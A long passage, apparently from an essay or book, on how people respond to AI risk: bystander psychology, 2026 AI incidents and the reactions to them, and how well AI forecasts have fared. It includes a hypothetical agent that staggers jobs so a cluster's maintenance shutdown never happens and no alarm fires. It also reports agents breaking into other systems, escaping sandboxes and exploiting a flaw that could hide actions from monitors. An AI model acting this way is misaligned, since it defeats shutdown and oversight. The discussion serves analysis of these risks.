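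Yampolskiy overstates the case by calling such goals "universal". More resources are useful for many goals, but getting them takes effort and may provoke opposition. A system asked to book a restaurant table has no reason to acquire a data centre. A system's goal may also include limits, such as never spending more than its owner allows. Most importantly, the argument depends on the system being an agent that pursues a goal consistently across situations. A language model that learned to continue text may not do this, though training it to complete long tasks could make it more like such an agent.

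The argument that an AI would seek power assumes only that power is a useful means to its goals, so it would apply equally to a system with no feelings. The objection that this is just another human projection is fair against anyone who imagines a machine that enjoys ruling. People can also project their own thinking when they judge which means would work best, since a much cleverer system might reach its goal with fewer resources than they think it needs.

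Even if the general prediction is correct, it doesn't specify how or when a system will behave as predicted. People who design a safeguard have to fill in those details, and may do so by asking what they would do in the system's place.

Suppose an engineering firm uses an AI agent to run its computer cluster, which should shut down for maintenance every Sunday night. The managers have heard that an agent with unfinished work may have a reason to avoid being switched off, so they imagine what an employee would do to keep his job. They set alarms for changed passwords, messages that argue against the shutdown, and attempts to copy the agent's software to another machine.

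The agent does none of this. Its training rewarded it for losing as little work as possible. The maintenance program waits whenever a job has less than ten minutes left to run, so the agent splits the firm's long calculations into thousands of short ones and staggers them so that one is always about to finish. No employee would have had the patience to do this by hand, and the managers never thought of it. The cluster doesn't shut down that Sunday or the next, and no alarm goes off. An alarm that went off whenever the cluster had run for eight days without a break would have caught the problem without the managers having to guess the agent's method.

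## Reacting to a danger that is not yet visible

A person can know that a danger exists and how fast it is growing, and still do nothing. Musk described this problem in 2017, when he predicted that people wouldn't know how to react to AI until they saw robots killing people in the street. Psychologists have studied similar inaction in ordinary emergencies.

### The smoke-filled room

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) asked Columbia University students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. After a few minutes, smoke began to pour from a vent in the wall. The psychologists watched through a one-way mirror for six minutes to see whether anyone would come out and report it.

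Eighteen of the 24 students who sat alone (75%) reported the smoke. Another ten each sat with two actors, who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Only one of those ten reported it, while the other nine stayed, coughing and waving the smoke away from their papers. The psychologists also tested eight groups of three real volunteers, and someone reported the smoke in only three of the groups (38%).

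Three people should be more likely than one to raise the alarm. If each member of a group had independently had the same 75% chance of acting as a lone student, the chance of at least one report would have been

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%.

Eight groups is a small sample, but luck is an unlikely explanation. Even if each group had been just as likely to report as a student alone, three or fewer of the eight would have reported only about 3% of the time.

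The students who stayed said afterwards that they had taken the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two had decided it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. They didn't say they had been afraid of looking foolish. Latané and Darley thought that each student had seen that the others were calm and concluded that nothing was wrong. Another explanation is that a student suspects a fire but is embarrassed to be the one who panics. The remedy depends on the explanation, since an embarrassed student needs an excuse to leave, while a student misled by the others' calm needs better evidence.

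FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, an open textbook chapter, describes a third possibility, diffusion of responsibility, in which people assume that someone else will deal with the problem. This fits the smoke experiment less well, because each student was apparently in danger himself. It may fit AI better, since a voter can easily assume that some agency is handling the risks.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm argument

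Yudkowsky applied the experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do about as wide a range of intellectual work as a person. He favours embarrassment as the explanation for the experiment's results. He points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, because most alarms are false. People leave anyway because the alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone knows about it and knows that everyone else knows, so nobody looks silly for walking out.

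He argues that AGI will never have an equivalent. Signs of danger will appear, but for several reasons people will always be able to dispute them.

Progress depends on what the best-informed people know, so everyone else learns of it late. Even the best-informed can be wrong until shortly before they succeed. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he supervised the first one.

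Milestones are also ambiguous, because the first impressive task a machine masters will often be one people wrongly thought required a great deal of intelligence. When Deep Blue won at chess, researchers learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence.

The signs that sceptical researchers say they are waiting for would also come too late. One is that they can see how to build AGI with the tools they have. Another is that their work stops feeling hard, which may never happen because laboratories pay their staff to do whatever is hard at the time. A third is that an AI seems truly clever in conversation. Yudkowsky thought this would mean that AGI had already arrived, but chatbots now impress many people who don't consider them AGI. The sign came earlier than he expected, and people still dispute what it means.

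Yudkowsky concludes that people should act on the evidence they have instead of waiting for an alarm. This advice is easier to defend than his prediction. A government can start preparing for AGI without knowing when it will arrive, just as a town can build a levee without knowing the date of the next flood.

### Real alarms and real bystanders

Katja Grace (2021) of AI Impacts agrees that embarrassment probably makes people underreact, but doubts that alarms solve the problem. In a filmed rerun of part of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm also rings. A woman who is alone jumps up to investigate, while people sitting with actors stay where they are. In another film, volunteers who hear an alarm wait for somebody to tell them what to do. Grace also describes a 1979 fire in a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant. Some diners reportedly wanted to finish their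 meals before leaving, though she isn't sure how well this explains the deaths.

Her evidence is mostly videos and tweets, so it can't show how often people ignore alarms. But it supports a logical objection to Yudkowsky's account. Common knowledge that leaving is acceptable requires everyone to be confident that everyone else will treat the alarm as a reason to leave, and anyone who has seen people ignore an alarm can't be confident of that. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people respond to fire alarms because schools drill them to, in which case governments could rehearse a response to AI dangers in the same way.

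Grace thinks concern grows in steps. As evidence accumulates, a few people risk looking foolish by speaking early, which makes it less embarrassing for the next person to speak. Society reacts more slowly than it should, but it does react, and no single event has to convince everyone at once.

Studies outside the laboratory also suggest that people are less passive than the smoke experiment implies. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues analysed 219 street conflicts recorded by surveillance cameras in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, for example by calming someone down, standing between the two sides or helping a victim. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened. Each extra bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would help by 1.1, so ten more would multiply them by about 2.6.

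These results are consistent with the idea that each person is less likely to act when others are present. Fewer than a quarter of the bystanders did anything, but there were enough of them that somebody usually helped. The results do conflict with the smoke experiment, in which a group as a whole was less likely to respond than one person. The most likely reason is that a fight is easy to recognize, while smoke can be mistaken for steam. In the terms of Gilbert's essay, a street fight has an agent with intent, and it is happening now. An AI system that could do serious harm but hasn't yet is much more like the smoke. If that is right, people will respond well to obvious AI attacks and poorly to ambiguous warnings, which is roughly what Musk predicted.

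However, having more people who could act helps only if one person's action is enough, as when a bystander pulls two men apart. One worried engineer can't slow down an industry.

### Birds, spacecraft and warm winters

Even without anyone watching, people may react too weakly for at least three other reasons.

The first is scope insensitivity, where concern barely rises with the number harmed. In a survey that William Desvousges and colleagues published in 1993, Americans said how much their households would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The third group offered only 10% more than the first to save a hundred times as many birds.

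Each person saw only one figure and had nothing to compare it with. The survey also described the deaths as shares of the bird population, from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%", so the three cases looked more alike than the raw numbers suggest. The economist Richard Carson later reviewed more than thirty surveys of this kind and found that in most, people offered more for larger benefits, though rarely in proportion. Concern about AI could show the same pattern. Someone already worried that a system might kill a million people may not worry much more on hearing that it might kill everyone.

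Near misses can also reassure people. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, had students and people from the space industry judge a fictional manager named Chris. Under time pressure, Chris had launched an unmanned spacecraft without investigating a possible design flaw. In one version, the mission went well. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the craft could keep transmitting because the sun happened to be in the right place. In a third, the sun was in the wrong place, and the craft was lost. People rated Chris about as highly after the near miss as after the trouble-free mission, and lower after the loss, although he had made the same decisions each time.

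These people treated a near miss as a success, although it is evidence of a hazard. In later work, Tinsley and Dillon found that people become more cautious when a near miss looks like a disaster that almost happened, but take more risks when it looks like proof that the system can cope. If a company reports that its safeguards caught an escaping AI agent, the public could therefore see the event as a warning or as proof that the safeguards work.

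The third mechanism is shifting baselines. People judge what is unusual by comparison with what they remember, which may be why, as Gilbert argued, they overlook slow change. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) compared local temperatures with more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States. People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for their county and the time of year, but if the unusual temperatures returned year after year, they posted less about them. People seemed to judge the weather against roughly the previous two to eight years.

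Even after people stopped remarking on extreme temperatures, the general mood of their posts still worsened in that weather, so they had stopped finding the heat and cold notable without becoming comfortable in them. Tweets measure what people think is worth mentioning, not what they would pay to prevent, and AI changes much faster than the climate. Still, shifting baselines are another reason people who follow every new AI model may underrate AI progress.

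### What people did in 2026

Events in 2026 allow a rough test of Musk's prediction. Between 21 July and 18 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures and reports that calls for caution gained wider support afterwards. The intrusions were real, but far from the catastrophe Musk had in mind.

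Google's break-ins dated from May, and the company disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked. People outside Google couldn't have reacted in June because they hadn't heard about the break-ins, so explaining their inaction doesn't require a theory of the brain.

Some people had called for action before any of these disclosures. In June, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were very slow. In mid-July, a week before OpenAI's disclosure, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body to test the most advanced models across the industry. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentions that plan and compares the mood in August to a motor race under a caution flag, though no formal agreement required anyone to slow down.

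The larger reactions came after the first disclosure. By 30 July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to control the speed of AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics accused the signers of virtue signalling, being naive about China, and asking the government to stop work they could stop themselves. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, alarm grew as more details about OpenAI's agents came out.

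In September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. On 29 September the White House announced an executive order and an accord with six companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Five days later President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

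On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and reports that no specific incident had prompted the decision. But the delay followed four months of incidents across the industry, so it is hardly an example of people acting before anything had gone wrong.

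Musk's prediction was wrong if taken literally, because companies and the government reacted without any killer robots. The weaker claim that visible trouble moves people more than arguments do fits the order of events much better, but the order doesn't prove it. AI was also becoming more capable during those months, so people may have been reacting to a danger that had actually grown. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

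The events also fit Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's. Over 1,100 people in the industry signed a warning, and each signature presumably made the next one less embarrassing. Yudkowsky allowed that the signs might become blatant very shortly before the end, so he could reply that this is what happened in 2026. That reply would make his prediction very hard to refute in time to be useful.

### How long the reactions lasted

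OpenAI's pause lasted only 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed training on 1 October, after using teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments. The agents found several, and OpenAI said it had repaired them. Some changes outlasted the pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company barred internet access during training and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The same report says that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't checked the fixes.

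OpenAI had also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* records that the company had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by late November. OpenAI may have solved the problem or become less cautious, and the release alone can't show which.

The accord still existed in early December, but its main deadlines lay ahead. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). One of the companies was Musk's SpaceX. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House had considered giving the accord legal force. But at the accord's launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according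 to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies agree on a limit they wouldn't cross until their ability to monitor models had caught up. They would set it using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) notes that he didn't say what the first limit should be and that no company was bound by one. Pachocki also conceded that new reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity.

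The break-ins seem to have worried people, even though none led to a catastrophe. That fits the later finding about events that look like a disaster narrowly avoided, rather than Dillon and Tinsley's first finding, which would have predicted reassurance. Shifting baselines are harder to assess. OpenAI called its July incident "unprecedented", and by the end of September KTVU's list had several similar entries. If people judge AI incidents as they judge the weather, the next one will get less attention even if it is worse. Researchers could check this by comparing the coverage of later break-ins with the damage they caused, but the record covers only a few months so far.

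### Competition as a rival explanation

Companies might act slowly even if everyone in them fully understood the danger. Suppose two laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma in which each must choose whether to pause or continue development. If both pause, each gets a benefit of 3. If both continue, each gets 1. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Whatever its rival does, each laboratory does better by continuing, so both continue and get 1. A fine of 2 for continuing would lead both to pause, even if nobody became more frightened or better informed. Continuing would then be worth 2 if the rival paused, less than the 3 from pausing, and −1 if the rival continued, less than the 0 from pausing.

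A report summarised by Fudan University applies the same reasoning to real laboratories. It argues that a company that stops alone falls behind and makes the world little safer, so it proposes a pause that begins only when laboratories in several countries stop together and can verify that the others have stopped.

The behaviour of the industry's own staff supports this explanation. The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" had plainly noticed the danger, and they asked the government to act because they didn't expect their employers to slow down alone. Amodei also seems alarmed, and he gave a similar reason for wanting legislation. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports his view that voluntary measures aren't enough and that only a law can make every company comply.

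Anthropic's six-week delay was modest, but it shows that competition doesn't rule out acting alone. Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors didn't punish the company immediately, though one day's trading is weak evidence of what the delay will cost.

Psychology can't be ruled out as part of the explanation. The students in the smoke-filled room had no competitors and no shares to protect, and most of those who weren't alone still sat and coughed. The two explanations are also hard to separate by timing, because both predict more caution after an incident than before it. A break-in makes a danger vivid, but it also exposes a company to lawsuits, angry customers and new laws. Better evidence would come from people who have little to gain from the race. If they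 were also slow to react when they had the same information as the laboratories, competition couldn't be the whole reason.

The incentive to keep developing AI quickly may rest partly on a common but mistaken belief that if the United States slowed down, China would carry on at the same speed and take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. A slower American industry would give them less to copy, so it would lose less of its lead than people expect. These estimates are rough, and the conclusion could fail if Chinese laboratories began to make more advances of their own. If the estimates are about right, correcting the belief would make a slowdown easier without making anyone more afraid of AI.

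## How forecasts about AI have turned out

Most experiments on how people judge growth and danger used epidemics, pollution figures or smoke. Forecasts about AI itself are a more direct test. If exponential growth bias affects them, they should usually predict slower progress than occurs. Anyone can check a forecast once its date has passed, if the forecaster said clearly what would count as being right.

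### Forecasts that were too slow

Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute is a non-profit organisation that studies how to make predictions more accurate. The 169 participants included specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts in tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have an answer. Four of the outcomes concerned AI, and both groups had thought them unlikely:

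| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition maths problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
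| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four misses are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be. All four forecasts depended on how fast language models would improve, so anyone who misjudged that in 2022 would probably have got all four wrong.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. A general tendency to underestimate growth would have led them to underestimate progress in both AI and climate technology.

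The institute also compared participants with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. If their main fault had been expecting too little change, they should at least have beaten the rule that predicts none. However, many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favored both rules. The results across all 38 questions therefore don't measure how well people extrapolate something that grows as fast as AI.

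The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to its *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In late 2025, it asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on one set of problems, reaching the median expert's 2030 forecast soon after the panel answered.

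That set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. A reader pointed out that earlier models had together solved three of the 15, though none had solved more than one. GPT-5.2 added only two new ones. Luck may also have helped. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time, and the chance that some model does so rises as more models take the test. The experts' forecast was still too low, because the question asked for the best score.

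*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that by spring 2026 both groups on the panel expected AI to have a greater impact than they had expected nine months earlier. One upward revision proves little, since good forecasters change their minds when they learn something new. But forecasters who expect to raise a forecast next year should raise it now, so if the panel keeps revising upwards year after year, its forecasts are probably too low each time.

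### Predictions for 2025

A survey of 421 people by AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, gives a more mixed picture. Most of them heard about it through that newsletter or social media, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were therefore among the people least likely to underestimate AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened:

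| Measure | At the time of the survey | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
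| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score to 24% before some people answered, and the organisers updated the figures they showed. Still, these results show nothing like the underestimates made by the volunteers in 1975, most of whom predicted less than a tenth of the correct pollution figure.

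Test scores can't rise above 100%, so they eventually level off, and it is hard to tell whether a forecast that flattens is mistaken or sensible. Revenue has no such ceiling, and forecasters got it badly wrong, partly because the starting figure was out of date. Epoch AI estimates that revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, which means it then grew about 4.8-fold in a year. Many participants said they had assumed it would double or triple, as it had before. Tripling $6.4 billion would still have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

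These people knew how to extend exponential growth. They underestimated revenue because, as with METR's time horizon, growth sped up.

### Forecasts that were too fast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. This scenario describes AI progress in detail, from clumsy assistants in 2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that rate, progress predicted to take 13 months would take 20.

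The figure depends on the averaging method. The group first averaged the predictions within each category, such as revenue or computing power, and then averaged the categories. Giving each prediction equal weight produces 75%, but seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which the group considers less informative than what AI can do. One of the scenario's graphs also contained an error, and METR's time horizon rose at 66% of the speed shown on that graph but at 104% of the speed on a corrected version.

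The scenario came closer on OpenAI's finances. The company's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted, though its market value was lower than predicted. In a later exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the group wrote that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading.

The group also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting a score of 85% by the middle of 2025, when the best was 74.5%. The people in AI Digest's survey predicted too high a score as well. But some of these forecasters may have been right about AI's abilities, because the test rejects some correct solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the test's 500 problems, had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. A model that solved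 everything correctly could therefore score only about 84%, less than either forecast. Models could still score higher than that, because they had seen some of the problems in training and could have repeated answers that the checks accept. Epoch AI found that models had together solved 87% of the problems.

Eli Lifland, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when writing began, and that such a detailed story is bound to be less likely than a vague one. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted speed, the step from fully automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking up 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved this period to mid-2028 through mid-2030. A government that dismissed the scenario for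 being too fast would therefore have only a year or two more before the step began.

Musk has made the same mistake on a larger scale. In a TED interview in April 2017, he said that a Tesla would drive itself from California to New York by the end of that year without anyone touching the controls, but Tesla did not make the trip in 2017. In July, at the governors' meeting where he talked about killer robots, he predicted that almost all new cars would be self-driving within ten years. That deadline is a few months away, and most new cars still need a driver. According to the e-Discovery Team's transcript, he also told the governors that transport would be among the first things to become fully autonomous, but language models could write essays and computer programs sooner.

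Musk also expected AI in general to progress faster than it did. In 2024 he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. *2025 in AI predictions* rates this prediction as mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to judge. Musk sells cars and AI, so he may gain from promising fast progress whether or not he believes in it.

The dates given in other forecasts of rapid progress have not yet arrived. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%.

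Whether forecasts overestimate or underestimate AI progress depends heavily on who makes them. Superforecasters, who developed their skill by predicting elections and wars, underestimated it. People who had spent years thinking about fast AI progress were roughly right or expected too much. Forecasters' knowledge and their choice of which trends to extend seem to matter more than any fixed tendency to underestimate growth.

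### How a question's wording changes the answer

Forecasts of more distant events depend surprisingly heavily on how somebody asks for them. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The largest, in October 2023, had 2,778 participants. Some estimated when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. These are the years by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance:

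| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ so much. Only the people who answered about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who answered about occupations had first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a difficult case may have made full automation seem further away, much as naming a cause of failure makes that cause seem more likely.

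The format of the question affected the forecasts even when the definition stayed the same. Some participants named the year by which they thought machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their answers implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues assigned people to the formats at random, so a difference in opinion can't explain why one figure is twice the other.

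Comparisons between years are safer, because the wording stayed almost the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers had learned something or were following an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. The habit can't fully explain their forecasts, since the 2016 answer was 45 years away. For 18 narrower tasks that researchers considered in 2016, their subsequent forecasts moved earlier for three and later for 15. That doesn't fit the idea that researchers always underestimate progress and then have to move their forecasts earlier.

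Wording has its largest known effect on estimates of extinction. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely humanity was to die out. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, when they answered in odds. The two versions also gave different examples of everyday probabilities, so the format may not have caused the whole difference. Reading that a coin has a 50% chance of landing tails may lead people to look for an answer between 1% and 99%, while reading about lightning may lead them to consider odds of one in millions.

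Experts may be less easily swayed. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute suggests, in the discussion under its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, that most experts in the tournament already had an opinion and that superforecasters are used to working with small probabilities. That is plausible, but the institute had tested the effect only on the public. Participants in the tournament had also received a list of seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were exactly 5%. This repetition could have moved some participants' estimates closer to 5%, though the superforecasters received the same list and gave a far lower figure.

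### Experts and superforecasters on catastrophe

The tournament's participants disagreed most about AI. Grace and colleagues quote its median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of extinction from any cause at 6%, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, at 20%. The median superforecaster's estimates were 1% for extinction and 9% for catastrophe.

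The institute hoped the two sides would persuade each other, and it paid people for convincing arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion, neither side had moved the other much. They find this puzzling if people weigh evidence impartially, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially about events too distant for anyone to prove them wrong soon. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term. Those participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

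Participants suggested more ordinary reasons. One, commenting under the institute's announcement, doubted that comment threads were suited to such complex topics. Another recalled a dozen mostly anonymous teammates who often took more than a week to reply, by which time this participant had forgotten nearly everything and had to rely on notes. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The groups also differed before the tournament began. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tournament shows that a cash prize isn't enough to change people's minds, but four months of slow correspondence is too weak a test to show that they can't change them.

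The results on AI progress support the experts' side of the argument, but how strongly depends on whether the four AI outcomes were independent. On each outcome, the experts gave the correct answer between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If all four reflect one surprise about language models, the evidence is closer to 3 to 1.

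Either way, the maths result is evidence about how fast AI improves. Extinction also depends on what highly capable systems would do and whether people could stop them, neither of which a maths test can measure. Across all 38 questions, the institute found almost no relation between a person's accuracy and their estimate of any long-term risk.

### Forecasts of harm

Forecasts of harm are harder to score, partly because they tend to be vague. In November 2014 Musk posted a comment on Edge, a website where scientists publish essays, and it soon disappeared. He wrote that the risk of something seriously dangerous happening lay within five years, or ten at most. The ten years ended in November 2024 without a disaster of the kind he usually warns about. But he didn't say what would count as seriously dangerous, and a risk can exist without anything going wrong. The AI break-ins of 2026 happened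 after the ten years ended, so they don't support his forecast even if they would have counted.

Kokotajlo was more specific in a 2021 essay about the following five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-writer of the AI 2027 scenario, praises the essay but lists some mistakes. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen. Two examples from one friendly review prove little, but they show that the same forecaster can underestimate how soon AI will gain an ability and overestimate the harm it will do.

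Something similar happened in AI Digest's survey. The median participant gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' potential to help create biological, chemical or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and OpenAI did. Yet participants overestimated public alarm, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. The weapons rating describes what a model could help someone do, so a higher rating doesn't mean that anybody has been hurt.

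It is too early to check the largest recent set of harm forecasts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk from AI. For 18 of these risks, the average expert saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no further precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

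These estimates are hard to combine into an overall risk. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But the categories overlap, and an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong to several. If all the categories described the same few events, the total might be little more than 21.5%. Dividing a danger into 24 named parts may also have raised the estimates, as unpacking did in the experiments on support theory. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

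Their threshold for a catastrophe was also much lower than the tournament's. Either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses would count. Hurricane Katrina did that much damage in 2005 but killed fewer than 2,000 people. By late 2030, economists may be able to say whether AI has caused a loss of that size, though they could still disagree about how much of it to blame on AI. The forecasts of extinction by 2100 are even harder to check, because nobody would be left to score them after an extinction, and humanity's survival would fit a forecast of 3% almost as well as one of 0.38%.

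## AI behaviour that specialists did not expect

Specialists' failure to foresee a new kind of AI behaviour is harder to measure than an error in forecasting a test score. Few specialists write down beforehand what they think a model won't do, and their memories of what they expected are unreliable once the behaviour has appeared.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after learning an outcome, how predictable it was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff told people how an event had ended and asked how likely that ending had been. Their estimates were higher than those of people who hadn't been told, even when the reported ending was false. Most of the people who were told an ending didn't notice that it had influenced them, and they overestimated what they would have known without it.

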